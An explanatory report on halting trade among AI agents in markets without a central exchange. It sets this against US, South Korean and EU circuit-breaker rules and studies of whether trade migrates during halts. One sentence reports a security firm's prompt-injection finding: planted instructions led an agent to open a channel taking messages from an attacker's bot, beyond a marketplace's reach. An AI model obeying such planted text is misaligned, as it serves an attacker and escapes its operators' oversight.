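# Who can halt trading between AI agents when there is no central exchange

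## Halts, circuit breakers and markets of AI agents

A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling, whoever orders it. Stock exchanges use halts when prices move so fast that traders cannot tell whether the cause is an error or news. American exchanges can all stop together because they share prices and rules, and one regulator oversees a known list of them. Software that buys and sells for people now trades in many places that have no common regulator and do not appear on any common list.

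An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying or contracting, on behalf of a person or organisation. Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work as a loop: the model plans a step, the software around it carries the step out, and the model reads the result and plans again. Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the study for the Australian government. An *agent marketplace* is any place or system where agents find each other and make deals, whether a company runs it or only shared software does. A *venue* is a single place where trade happens, such as an exchange, a platform or a program on a blockchain.

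A *circuit breaker* is a halt, or a milder restriction, that a rule triggers automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A *kill switch* stops a particular agent, firm or system, usually because somebody decides to use it. *Halt authority* is the recognised power to order a halt that others must obey. A platform's kill switch for its own site gives it no halt authority over other sites. Reid and colleagues, like many writers, use "circuit breaker" both for a cap on how fast one agent may act and for a pause of a whole market, which can obscure this distinction. An owner can impose the cap alone, but the pause needs halt authority or an agreement that the operators made beforehand.

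A market with no central exchange may be fragmented or decentralized. In a *fragmented market*, trade happens on several venues, and each venue has an operator who can stop it. American shares trade this way. In a *decentralized market*, some or all venues have no operator who can stop them alone. A program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, may go on filling orders even if its author wants it to stop. Halting a fragmented market requires all its operators to act at once, while a decentralized market may have nobody who can be asked to halt it.

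### A price cycle among shopping agents

Reid and colleagues give an example of trouble that no single participant could stop. It could arise in a market, such as insurance or energy retail, where a few large sellers offer much the same service and many customers have agents that shop for them. One seller cuts its price slightly, a large number of agents switch to it at once, and the surge in demand leads it to raise its price. The agents then switch to whichever rival is now cheapest, that rival raises its price too, and the cycle repeats.

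An example with invented numbers shows why the cycle feeds itself. Suppose retailers A, B and C each supply 100,000 homes at £100 a month, and A cuts its price to £98. By morning A has 300,000 customers. It bought energy for only a third of them, so it has to buy the rest at short notice on worse terms, and it raises its price to £110. The agents then switch to B and C in equal numbers. Each now has 150,000 homes, 50% more than it planned for, and raises its price to £105. A has contracted energy and no customers, so it cuts its price back to £98 and all the agents return. With human customers, the cycle would probably not have started. If 2% of the other 200,000 households had noticed the cut in the first month and switched, A would have gained only 4,000 homes.

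Every agent in this example works correctly and finds its user the cheapest tariff. The trouble arises because many agents act on the same signal at once, and each round's outcome becomes the signal for the next.

The example is hypothetical, and the study reports no real case of it. The nearest real event is the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion from American share values and involved ordinary trading algorithms, not language models. Sources differ on how much to blame the software. Reid and colleagues call algorithmic trading a contributor, while Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, say that interaction between fast trading programs is "thought to be the explanation". Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give a reason why newer agents could be prone to similar crashes. Firms may run copies of one agent,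 both inside a company and across several, and copies tend to make the same mistake together. These mistakes do not cancel out across the market as the scattered errors of many different people would.

Besides halts, Reid and colleagues list mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting deal, and monitoring of the whole agent population with staged pauses or rate limits. If every agent faced the same delay, they would all still move together, only later. The delay would help by giving sellers and regulators time to react, which may be enough for a mild cycle.

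### The five jobs in a halt

If the cycle is serious enough that somebody should stop it, doing so involves five separate jobs, and one party may not be able to do them all.

The first is recognizing that a halt is needed. Retailer A sees only its own customers arrive and leave, and an agent sees only one household's tariff. Only someone with figures from all three retailers can see that the whole population is cycling between them.

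Someone has to decide whether fast switching between tariffs justifies a halt, since it also happens in healthy competition and a mistaken halt would keep households on a bad tariff. A circuit breaker makes that decision by a threshold set in advance. A person can weigh the circumstances, but may be too slow for agents that reprice and switch overnight.

The third job is stopping the retailers together. If only A refuses new customers, the surge moves to B and C. The fourth is making the stop hold, since agents that cannot switch on the retailers' own sites may try a broker or a foreign platform. This shift of trade from a halted venue to an open one is called *migration*. A halt resists migration best at a point that deals cannot easily avoid. One candidate is the *payment rail*, a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network.

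The last problem is how to restart trading. If every retailer reopens at the same minute, with the old prices and a queue of pending switches, the cycle resumes. Somebody must choose when and in what order retailers reopen, and decide what happens to contracts that were half finished when trading stopped.

### How agents trade in late 2026

Agent commerce is usually pictured as an errand. In an example from *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and the agent searches, compares and books without further input from the user. *Agentic Web* also mentions ChatGPT Agent, a general agent that OpenAI released in July 2025, buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. In these errands the buyer is an agent and the seller is an ordinary airline or shop.

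The card networks have built the most formal version. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards. The cardholder authorises an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and both banks can each recognise that an agent made it. Visa and the payments company Stripe launched similar systems over the same period. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokenized versions of the customer's own card, which replace the real card number with a stand-in, the payments news site PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The company has since formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese technology group Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

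Little money moves through these systems so far. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and expects to double that number within months, but its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agentic commerce "remains very small in the big scheme" of the business. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of worldwide e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value, which makes the average agent purchase about half the size of the average online purchase. Forecasts for 2030 range from $5 trillion down to a tiny fraction of that.

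McInerney sees people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). If an assistant recommends a kettle and the user buys it themselves, the assistant may never appear in the payment figures. It could still contribute to a mass switch if enough users follow the same advice on the same day.

Anyone can also run an open-source personal agent on their own account, outside the companies' products. OpenClaw appeared in January 2026 and Hermes in March. Reid and colleagues describe OpenClaw agents that check in to flights, work through customer-service systems and manage personal accounts across the open web. Consumers install such tools without the risk review a bank would carry out.

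Blockchains supply the largest counts of agent payments but the weakest evidence that agents are trading. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for data or computing, with a separate blockchain payment for each purchase. The payments are made in a stablecoin, a digital token tied to an ordinary currency. x402 has recorded hundreds of millions of payments, but Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, reject enthusiasts' claim that this total proves an economy of agents exists. The service that submits each payment also covers its transaction fee, so an interested party can manufacture activity almost for free. The ledger doesn't show who controls a payment, so a person paying themselves through two accounts would look like a sale. Card networks are also entering this market. Mastercard and the blockchain infrastructure firm Alchemy launched a joint payment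 option for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026).

Most of this trade is an agent buying from an ordinary shop. Trade with an agent on both sides looks rarer still, and the known business cases tend to have a human at one end. Software from the firm Pactum negotiates with Walmart's human suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates by phone and email with hauliers who are, for now, largely people. Programs do compete with each other in online advertising auctions and in marketplaces where retailers reprice against each other many times a day. But much of that software is specialised, and the big advertising systems do not yet admit language-model agents or agents that customers bring themselves. Companies interviewed by the Gradient Institute in mid-2026 also owned several agents but rarely connected them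 on purpose. The interviews covered only a selection of firms, so they show a pattern but not what share of all firms it applies to.

Small trading volumes are a fair reason to doubt that a general halt is urgent. Reid and colleagues argue that shared circuit breakers are cheaper to build while the market is forming and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on the market. They offer no measurements to support this judgement.

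### Who governs the place where agents meet

The same study sorts deployments into three tiers according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that meet.

Under *singular governance* one organisation deploys every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing system. It can switch off the whole system, but this takes care, because an agent may have started helper agents that keep running after their supervisor stops. Under *federated governance* several organisations accept common rules, either by agreeing on them or because a platform sets the terms. The paper compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes through two national regulators and two air traffic systems but is routine because an international framework covers it. An online marketplace can similarly write a pause into its terms. In *open environments* agents meet with no shared framework,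 and it is sensible to distrust a stranger's agent at first.

Where an organisation deploys its agents determines their tier, however capable they are. Agents can also leave a tier without the organisation intending it. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs planted instructions that led an OpenClaw agent to open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. A marketplace's halt would not cover activity in such a channel.

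Reid and colleagues list Mastercard's Agent Pay among the open-environment deployments, even though Mastercard binds banks and merchants to extensive rules. The label makes sense for the search, because an agent can look for goods anywhere on the web, which nobody governs as a whole. The agent then pays over a network that Mastercard does govern. So somebody could stop the payment in such a deal, even though nobody could stop the search across the web.

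The open tier has what the paper calls an "absence of convening authority". No central party has the standing to issue identities to agents, enforce a shutdown across deployments or set any other rule for the whole population. The paper also finds that nobody has convened operators to agree on circuit-breaker conventions across platforms. Volunteers can build shared systems, but these cover only those who join, and an operator whose agents most needed stopping would have little reason to join. The lack of a central authority affects all five jobs, because a halt has no recognised decision-maker and there is no list of those who must obey it. Hadfield and Koh make a related point from economics. A company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and agents have no equivalent. Even counting agents is hard. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers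 found more than 1.5 million agents but could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind them.

Reid and colleagues describe the absence of an authority over the whole population of agents, but they leave legal doctrine outside their scope. Every agent's owner lives under some government, so it remains an open question how much control a court or regulator could exert through the owners it can find.

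### How sealed off an agent economy is

Where trade between agents develops, the damage from a failure or a halt depends on how closely that trade is connected to the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. Such an economy may be intentional, meaning that someone designed it, or emergent, meaning that it grew out of many separate decisions to adopt agents. It may also be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa.

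They expect the agent economy to be emergent and highly permeable by default. A fully emergent and permeable economy would amount to agents taking part in the existing human economy, and the card payments of 2026 are already close to that. A flash crash among agents could then spill into ordinary business. One remedy they consider is a separate currency for agents, with controls on its exchange into ordinary money. Halting that exchange could contain a crisis without interrupting human trade. In a permeable economy, a halt would also stop grocery purchases and invoice payments, so whoever orders it has to weigh that harm against the harm of letting the agents continue.

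The authors concede that complete sealing would be useless, because agents that cannot reach real goods and services have little to offer anyone. Partial sealing is difficult because permeability results from everybody's choices together and no single actor controls it. Using it to make halts less disruptive would therefore require the same kind of agreement among separate operators as a common halt.

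## How securities regulators stop trading on every exchange at once

American shares trade on 17 competing exchanges and on private venues run by brokers. Trading stops on all of them when the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies, falls far enough. The exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), first adopted a common halt in 1988 and set today's thresholds in 2012.

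### One index and three thresholds

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes a rule that stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index closed at 7,353.73 points on 5 November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The next day's thresholds were about 6,839, 6,398 and 5,883 points. The index had fallen 4.36% on 5 November, its largest drop in 19 months but less than the 7% needed to stop trading.

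After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall halts trading. The normal trading day ends at 4:00, and the exchanges did not want a pause to disrupt the close. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc* (2012) records that several commenters objected to this cutoff. They feared a severe fall late in the day and wanted a 13% drop after 3:25 to end trading until the next morning. The New York Stock Exchange replied that a 15-minute halt so late would upset an orderly close. That is a weak answer, since the commenters wanted trading to end for the day, but the cutoff stayed in place.

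The halt also covers trading outside the stock exchanges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, stops them from trading shares "over the counter", away from any exchange. Options exchanges must also halt whenever the share market does, which stops trading in options, the rights to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Index futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index, come under another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, reports that no market-wide breaker binds the derivatives exchanges as a group, but at least some of them have their own rules that stop trading when shares stop.

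### The same rule in every rulebook

Each exchange has the market-wide halt in its own rulebook, though Sidley describes it as part of a joint plan that also covers single stocks. Cboe (2026), for instance, cites the halt as part of Rule 11.16 in a filing to rearrange the rules of one of its exchanges. To change such a rule, an exchange must file the new text with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it.

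Changing the halt everywhere therefore requires all the exchanges to file matching rule changes. Fifteen exchanges and FINRA did so together on 27 September 2011. The SEC received ten comment letters, opened proceedings on whether to reject the filings, and approved all sixteen in one order on 31 May 2012. It had approved the first halt rules in stages, starting with the New York Stock Exchange and three other bodies on 19 October 1988 and ending with the last regional exchange in January 1989.

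The 2012 version of the market-wide circuit breaker ran as a pilot for almost ten years. When the SEC made it permanent in 2022, the New York Stock Exchange took on duties to maintain it. The exchange must take part in every industry-wide test and keep records of members that report they could not process the test messages. Together with the other exchanges, it must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt and review the circuit breaker whenever the market falls 5%.

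### Price bands for single stocks

The exchanges and FINRA jointly run the limit up-limit down plan to handle the collapse of a single stock, which a market-wide halt does not address. The plan sets a price band for each stock and prevents trades outside that band on every venue.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the price bands are calculated. The reference price is the average of trades over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. Shares of large companies and heavily traded funds can trade up to 5% above or below the reference price, and most other shares up to 10%. The bands are wider for shares at $3 or less, and for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of the day. So a large company's share with a reference price of $25 can normally trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

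Two data processors, one of them run by Nasdaq, calculate and publish the bands. Suppose the share is falling, and the lowest price that any seller on any exchange will accept reaches the lower band, $23.75. The share then enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. If a buyer takes the offer or the seller withdraws it within that time, trading continues. If not, the share's primary listing exchange must declare a five-minute pause. It may also declare one when the best bid has fallen below the band but the best offer is still inside, a condition that arose more than a million times in 2025.

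Shares entered limit states 97,195 times that year, but only 10,763 of these led to pauses, about 43 per trading day. The 15-second wait before a pause evidently gives buyers and sellers time to resolve many price moves themselves. About 65% of the pauses involved shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no reason to recalibrate the price bands, but its members represent the exchanges and FINRA, who run the plan. Its figures also measure how often pauses happen, not whether they improve prices.

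### Halts that somebody has to decide on

Regulators can also stop trading by decision. Sidley's summary gives the SEC three such powers:

- It can suspend trading in a single security for up to 10 days.
- It can suspend all trading for up to 90 days, if it notifies the President and the President does not disapprove.
- In an emergency it can suspend or restrict trading for up to 10 days, and extend the order up to 30 days while the emergency lasts.

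An emergency here means, roughly, a major disturbance of prices, settlement or the working of the markets. The SEC must consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC unless the emergency makes that impracticable. The law exempts government and municipal bonds from all of these powers.

The President can end a 90-day suspension or an emergency order early but, according to Sidley, cannot start one. The CFTC can direct futures exchanges to take whatever action it thinks necessary to restore orderly trading. It can do this when it has reason to believe that somebody is manipulating the market, that a government has acted in a way that affects a commodity, or that another major disturbance is distorting prices. Sidley mentions no fixed time limit for these directions. FINRA can suspend off-exchange trading in a share when the primary listing exchange has halted trading in that share,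 or when FINRA sees "extraordinary market activity".

An exchange can suspend trading in a share it lists, but it must promptly tell the SEC when and why. The suspension can continue until the SEC believes the exchange is using it to get around the delisting rules.

### What the crashes of 1987, 1997 and 2010 changed

The common halt dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. The first version measured falls in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, in points. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. In 1988 these were drops of 12% and 19%. Share prices then rose so much that by July 1996 the same point falls amounted to only 4.5% and 7%, so the unchanged rule would stop trading after much smaller percentage drops.

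The SEC let the exchanges shorten the halts in 1996 and raise the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and prices fell again until they hit the 550-point trigger. The industry concluded that declines of this size did not justify stopping the market, and the SEC approved replacing the point triggers with declines of 10%, 20% and 30%.

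The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger a market-wide halt because the thresholds were too high. Prices fell 9% and then rebounded. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because prices reached their low at about 2:45 p.m. and the rules at the time did not require a halt for a 10% fall after 2:30. The exchanges also had no common rule for pausing trading in a single stock.

To fix these problems, the exchanges lowered the market-wide thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, switched to the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark, recalculated the triggers daily and cut the shorter halts to 15 minutes. For single stocks, they first adopted a temporary circuit breaker and then replaced it with the price bands.

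SIFMA, a trade association, wanted a large number of single-stock halts to trigger a market-wide halt. It argued that nobody can calculate the index accurately when enough large stocks are paused. The New York Stock Exchange thought the change was premature without experience of the price bands. The 2022 rule still uses the index alone to trigger a market-wide halt.

### The four halts of March 2020

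The new thresholds went untested for eight years, until the index fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 as the pandemic spread. A study by the exchanges and their advisers found only 16 days since 1962 with a fall that large, including these four.

On each of the four days, the New York Stock Exchange expected a halt and opened a conference call called the Intermarket Bridge. It also emailed a prepared list of staff at the other exchanges, the futures markets, FINRA, both regulators and the clearing houses that settle trades. When the index reached the halt threshold, halt messages went out, and more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options series stopped trading. The call stayed open until every share was trading again.

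The halts did not stop every trade immediately. Over the four days, about 5,000 options trades went through after the halt messages, and the exchanges cancelled them. About 4,400 futures and options on futures also traded in the first minute after a halt began. Nasdaq's options markets later reworked their systems to respond faster. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and all other securities within 30.

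It is much less certain that the halts calmed investors. The New York Stock Exchange believed they had, because prices became steadier afterwards. The SEC called the evidence on volatility inconclusive, though it found no sign that the halts had done harm. Three of the halts came just after the opening, the one on 16 March at 9:30:01, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices also usually swing most at the opening and settle as the day goes on, with or without a halt. Some shares became more volatile after trading resumed.

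The index kept falling after each of the four halts, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close. The exchanges' study used this as evidence against an old worry about circuit breakers, that traders rush to sell as a threshold approaches and so push the price towards it. An SEC advisory subcommittee had recommended a first threshold of 10% in 2016 for that reason, after evidence of such selling near a 7% limit in China. The falls past 7% are weak evidence, because the worry is about how fast traders sell before the price reaches the threshold. The study has better evidence from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%, though one day cannot settle the question.

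### The gap at night

Common rules covered only the daytime session, so in March 2020 index futures and SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index, traded under different limits overnight. Their prices should move almost together. But outside stock market hours the futures, which trade at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), could fall no more than 5%. After that they stayed open but could not trade any lower, while SPY had no such limit.

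*Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, examines three sessions in which the futures were stuck at their limit of minus 5% while the fund kept falling, until the two were more than 2% apart. The fund's share of their combined trading rose from 4% to 20%, while the total shrank. Each time the limit lifted in the morning, the futures immediately dropped to the level the fund's price had implied.

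Optiver is a trading firm and wants markets to stay open, but the gap is simply the difference between two prices, and Optiver praises the coordinated daytime halts. It asked for the same halt, with a pause and a reopening, to apply to both products at night. CME instead widened its overnight limit to 7% in October 2020, which leaves less room for a gap but does not make the two products stop together.

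Overnight trading matters more now because the exchanges themselves are adding it. They planned to start a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on 6 December 2026, mostly for investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up 0.8% of all share trading in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

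Price bands for single stocks also apply overnight, in a weaker form that the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved in August. The primary listing exchange calculates each stock's band itself, once a night, and sends it to the processors by 8:55 p.m. The floor is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the ceiling is 20% above the higher. If a share closed at $100 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. was at $105, it can trade overnight between $80 and $126.

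Every venue open at night must keep its trades inside the same band, but touching the band does not cause an automatic pause. A person at the primary listing exchange decides whether to call a halt, for example when orders keep arriving outside the band, and a share halted this way stays halted until the night session ends. The SEC calls this a first step. The exchanges are to collect data on night trading and propose a permanent version.

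### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea's halt looks much like the American one. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that the country's exchange operator stopped trading on 28 July 2026, after its main index had been more than 8% down for over a minute. The halt lasts 20 minutes, and a 10-minute auction follows. Earlier that morning the operator had used a milder tool, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts program trading, in which software places the orders, but lets people go on trading. A venue can use a sidecar only if it can tell software from people, which agent marketplaces often cannot do.

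The European Union has no common threshold for halting trading. Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities trading, requires each venue to be able to halt or constrain trading when a price moves sharply on its own market or a related one. Each venue must set its own thresholds to suit its instruments and traders. It reports them to the national regulator, which passes them on to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA).

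In Europe, a venue that halts trading in an instrument must notify the authorities if it is an important market for that instrument. Only then do the authorities decide whether other venues should halt too. Those venues can keep trading while officials confer, and that delay is long for trading software. Whether trading actually moves to them is an empirical question. In the United States, the exchanges settled in advance whether a halt on one should extend to the others.

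In return for the slower response, venues get more flexibility in how they halt trading. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS)* (2025), which also covers circuit breakers, records a complaint from bond market respondents that bond prices mostly form away from the venues, so a price can jump on a venue without anything being wrong. ESMA accepted the point and let venues without a continuous order book or regular auctions use other arrangements to halt or constrain trading. Much of what agents buy is closer to a thinly traded bond than to a large company's share, so a uniform percentage threshold would also halt that trading when nothing was wrong.

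Lawmakers tightened Article 48 in 2024, after the 2022 energy crisis. Venues must now also be able to halt trading in "emergency situations" and publish the principles behind their thresholds. If a venue fails to act while trading is disorderly, the national authority can step in. ESMA's draft standards would make venues review their thresholds every year and consider relevant prices on other markets. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reports that the European Commission has since made another part of ESMA's package, on trading volumes, into law. ESMA's older guidelines remain in force until the circuit-breaker standards apply.

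### What the system rests on

The American halt depends on six conditions. That is an inference from how it works and where it failed, since nobody has deliberately run a halt with one condition missing. The nights of March 2020 are the closest to such a test. Both products had licensed venues and public prices but no common rule, and their prices diverged.

The first condition for a market-wide halt is a closed list of venues. The SEC can name everyone who has to obey, currently 17 exchanges, plus FINRA for trading elsewhere. A new exchange needs the SEC's approval before it opens, so it is on the list from the start. Agent marketplaces have no such list, and anyone can start a marketplace.

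The exchanges also agree on what they are stopping, because a share of a given company is the same thing on all of them and has one symbol. Tokenized shares, which are blockchain tokens that stand for ordinary shares, are starting to make this less clear. Agents buy insurance policies, freight and hotel rooms, which are harder to match across sellers. Two insurance policies, for example, may differ in every clause. To halt trading in "household energy tariffs", somebody would first have to decide which contracts count. The problem is smaller for a seat on a particular flight, which is easier to identify.

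American processors combine the quotes of all securities exchanges, so every venue works from the same price band. AI agents trading without a central exchange have almost no shared price data. The three retailers in the tariff example, for instance, have no such processor.

Agent operators also lack a common rule, since nobody has convened them to write one. A meeting alone would not be enough, because the stock exchanges did not rely on goodwill. They filed their sixteen texts with a regulator that could refuse them and had spent more than twenty years revising the rule with them.

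A lead venue decides the cases that the rule leaves open. For shares, this is the primary listing exchange, which has undisputed authority to declare a pause. Hotel rooms and insurance policies have no listing exchange. A very large platform might take on this role in practice if others took their prices from it, but its rivals would have no duty to stop trading when it did.

Lastly, there has to be a penalty for ignoring the halt. U.S. law requires exchanges to follow their own rules, which include the halt. This duty is strict enough that 24X, an exchange that offers overnight trading, asked the SEC in December 2025 to exempt it from certain requirements of its own rulebook. Agent platforms can penalize only their own users and members. For example, a marketplace can ban a seller, and a card network can enforce its rules on a bank. An operator that doesn't belong to the platform or network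 faces no such penalty for staying open, and may gain customers from those that closed.

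## Whether trade moves elsewhere when only one market halts

A halt that covers all venues, like the American one, takes years of rule-writing and a regulator to enforce it. That effort makes sense only if a venue achieves little by halting alone. The usual argument is that traders would move to the venues still open, where the price could keep falling. Researchers have tested this on stock markets since the 1980s. Trade sometimes moves, but in the two largest studies most of it stopped.

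### Why economists expected trade to move

A government commission partly blamed the crash of October 1987 on a hedging technique that made large investors sell more index futures as share prices dropped, though later studies doubted that the technique mattered so much. The commission also recognized that the stock and futures markets would have to halt together. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy draws the general lesson that halting one connected market will "inevitably lead participants to move to another".

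In *Coordinating circuit breakers in stock and futures markets* (1990), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Morris argued that trade moves elsewhere when only one market halts. Clapham, Gomber and Panz summarise the reasoning in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (2017). If the stock exchange halts and the futures exchange does not, investors who still want to sell turn to futures. The futures market then has to absorb more orders, and its prices swing more. Morris concluded, without a statistical test, that circuit breakers work only if every venue triggers them at the same moment.

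*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models the idea mathematically. In the model, traders rush to trade before a threshold is reached, an effect the exchanges later looked for in March 2020. The paper also models a "dominant" market, where trading is easy, linked to a smaller "satellite" market. As traders switch to the satellite, price swings shrink on the dominant market and grow on the satellite.

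In Subrahmanyam's own summary of this model, the halt covers both markets, and traders switch anyway. Clapham and colleagues describe it as a model where only the dominant market has a circuit breaker, and cite it as the theoretical case for coordinating halts. The model gives a reason to expect migration around halts, but it is weaker support for a common halt than its reputation suggests. Its prediction is still worth testing on halts in the main market alone, when volume and price swings should rise on the venues that stay open.

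### German shares from 2011 to 2015

Clapham and colleagues tested the prediction on the 30 large companies in Germany's DAX index. Their shares traded mainly on Xetra, the electronic system of the exchange operator Deutsche Börse, and also on three rivals, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats. The four venues together handled about 99% of the trading on public order books.

When a share's price moved too far, Xetra interrupted normal trading and held an auction. Traders could enter orders for two minutes, plus a random extra of up to 30 seconds, but nothing traded until the auction set a single price. The rivals rejected individual orders priced far from the market but otherwise kept trading, so Xetra's interruptions were a good test of what happens when only one market halts. The study found 3,048 interruptions between January 2011 and September 2015 and kept 2,337, mainly dropping those that overlapped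 or fell close to a scheduled auction.

Trade did not move to the rivals. Their combined trading in an average share fell by 86%, from €320,000 a minute in the 15 minutes before an interruption to about €40,000 a minute during it. Trading on them also became more expensive, as the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, rose from 0.10% to 0.41% of the share's price. Depth, the value of orders waiting close to the current price, fell by 82%. Price swings on the rivals shrank by 36%, although the theory predicted they would grow.

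Xetra's volume per minute fell by 64% during the interruptions. Its rivals' volume fell further, so Xetra's share of trading rose from 66% to 79%. The higher share therefore isn't evidence that trade moved to Xetra.

The same study compared shares by how fragmented their trading was between venues. It measured fragmentation as one divided by the sum of the venues' squared market shares, so a single venue scores 1 and two equal venues score 2. The more fragmented a share's trading was, the more strongly it shifted towards Xetra during an interruption, although stronger rivals might be expected to draw more trade away. The authors concluded that venues need not coordinate their circuit breakers as long as traders agree on one dominant market. They added that traders might stop agreeing at some higher level of fragmentation, and coordination could then become necessary.

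### The hidden halt across Europe

A two-minute auction in 30 well-known shares is a narrow test. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the EU's markets authority, ESMA, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) found 8,896 circuit breakers on 20 venues between April and December 2016, in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments. They noted whether each one occurred on the *reference market*, the venue whose prices the others follow, or on a satellite venue.

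When the reference market halted, satellite markets stayed open but behaved as if they had halted too. Traders there cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed. The spread rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, and volatility fell by 70%. The paper calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker and attributes it to investors waiting for the reference market to set the new price.

When a satellite halted, however, trade did move elsewhere. Orders sent to the reference market, the larger venue, rose by 28%. Spreads there did not change and volatility rose only a little, but spreads on the other satellites clearly widened.

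To compare prices before and after each halt, Guillaumie and colleagues had to drop any halt that came within ten minutes of another on the same share. They acknowledge that these repeated halts are the clearest cases of stress. They do have some evidence on stress from 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union, when they counted 1,250 circuit breakers. Each venue applied its own rules, and they report no market-wide problem.

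### New York, where trade did move

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) sometimes opens a share late because its buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. Other venues can trade the share in the meantime. *When a halt is not a halt* (Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides, 2011) studies these delays. According to Clapham and colleagues' account of the paper, trading on other venues rose significantly during the delays, but trading costs and volatility there were extremely high.

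Chakrabarty and colleagues found that while the NYSE was halted, orders on other venues gathered around the price at which it eventually opened. The early trades therefore helped establish that price, and trading after the opening went better. Halting trading everywhere would have spared some investors a bad price, but the exchange would have opened with less information. The researchers did not conclude that regulators should prevent trading elsewhere during a halt.

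The clearest case of trading moving elsewhere followed a technical fault at the NYSE, which suspended all trading at 11:32 a.m. on 8 July 2015 and reopened 3 hours and 38 minutes later. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After the NYSE Trading Suspension* (2016) found that $87.3 billion of NYSE-listed company shares changed hands that day, well within the usual range. Nasdaq and several other exchanges took over the trading. In the minutes around the suspension, the average spread rose by 47%, to 0.27%, and the value of orders at the best prices fell by 20%. Trading conditions worsened far less than in Germany.

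In two European outages in 2020, by contrast, trading mostly did not move to other exchanges. Xetra failed for about three hours on 1 July, and Euronext, which runs several national exchanges, failed on 19 October. Optiver's *Building resilience in EU equity markets* reports that trading in the affected stocks dropped on all European exchanges on those days, while the failed exchange's market share "barely moved". Transactions in DAX stocks fell 35% on the day of the Xetra failure, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Boerse’s Outage Fuels 35% Volume Crash in German Stocks*. A failure of the Swiss exchange was an exception. According to a blog post on Finextra, total trades fell by about 30%, but rival venues traded as much as before or more.

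### Why the results differ

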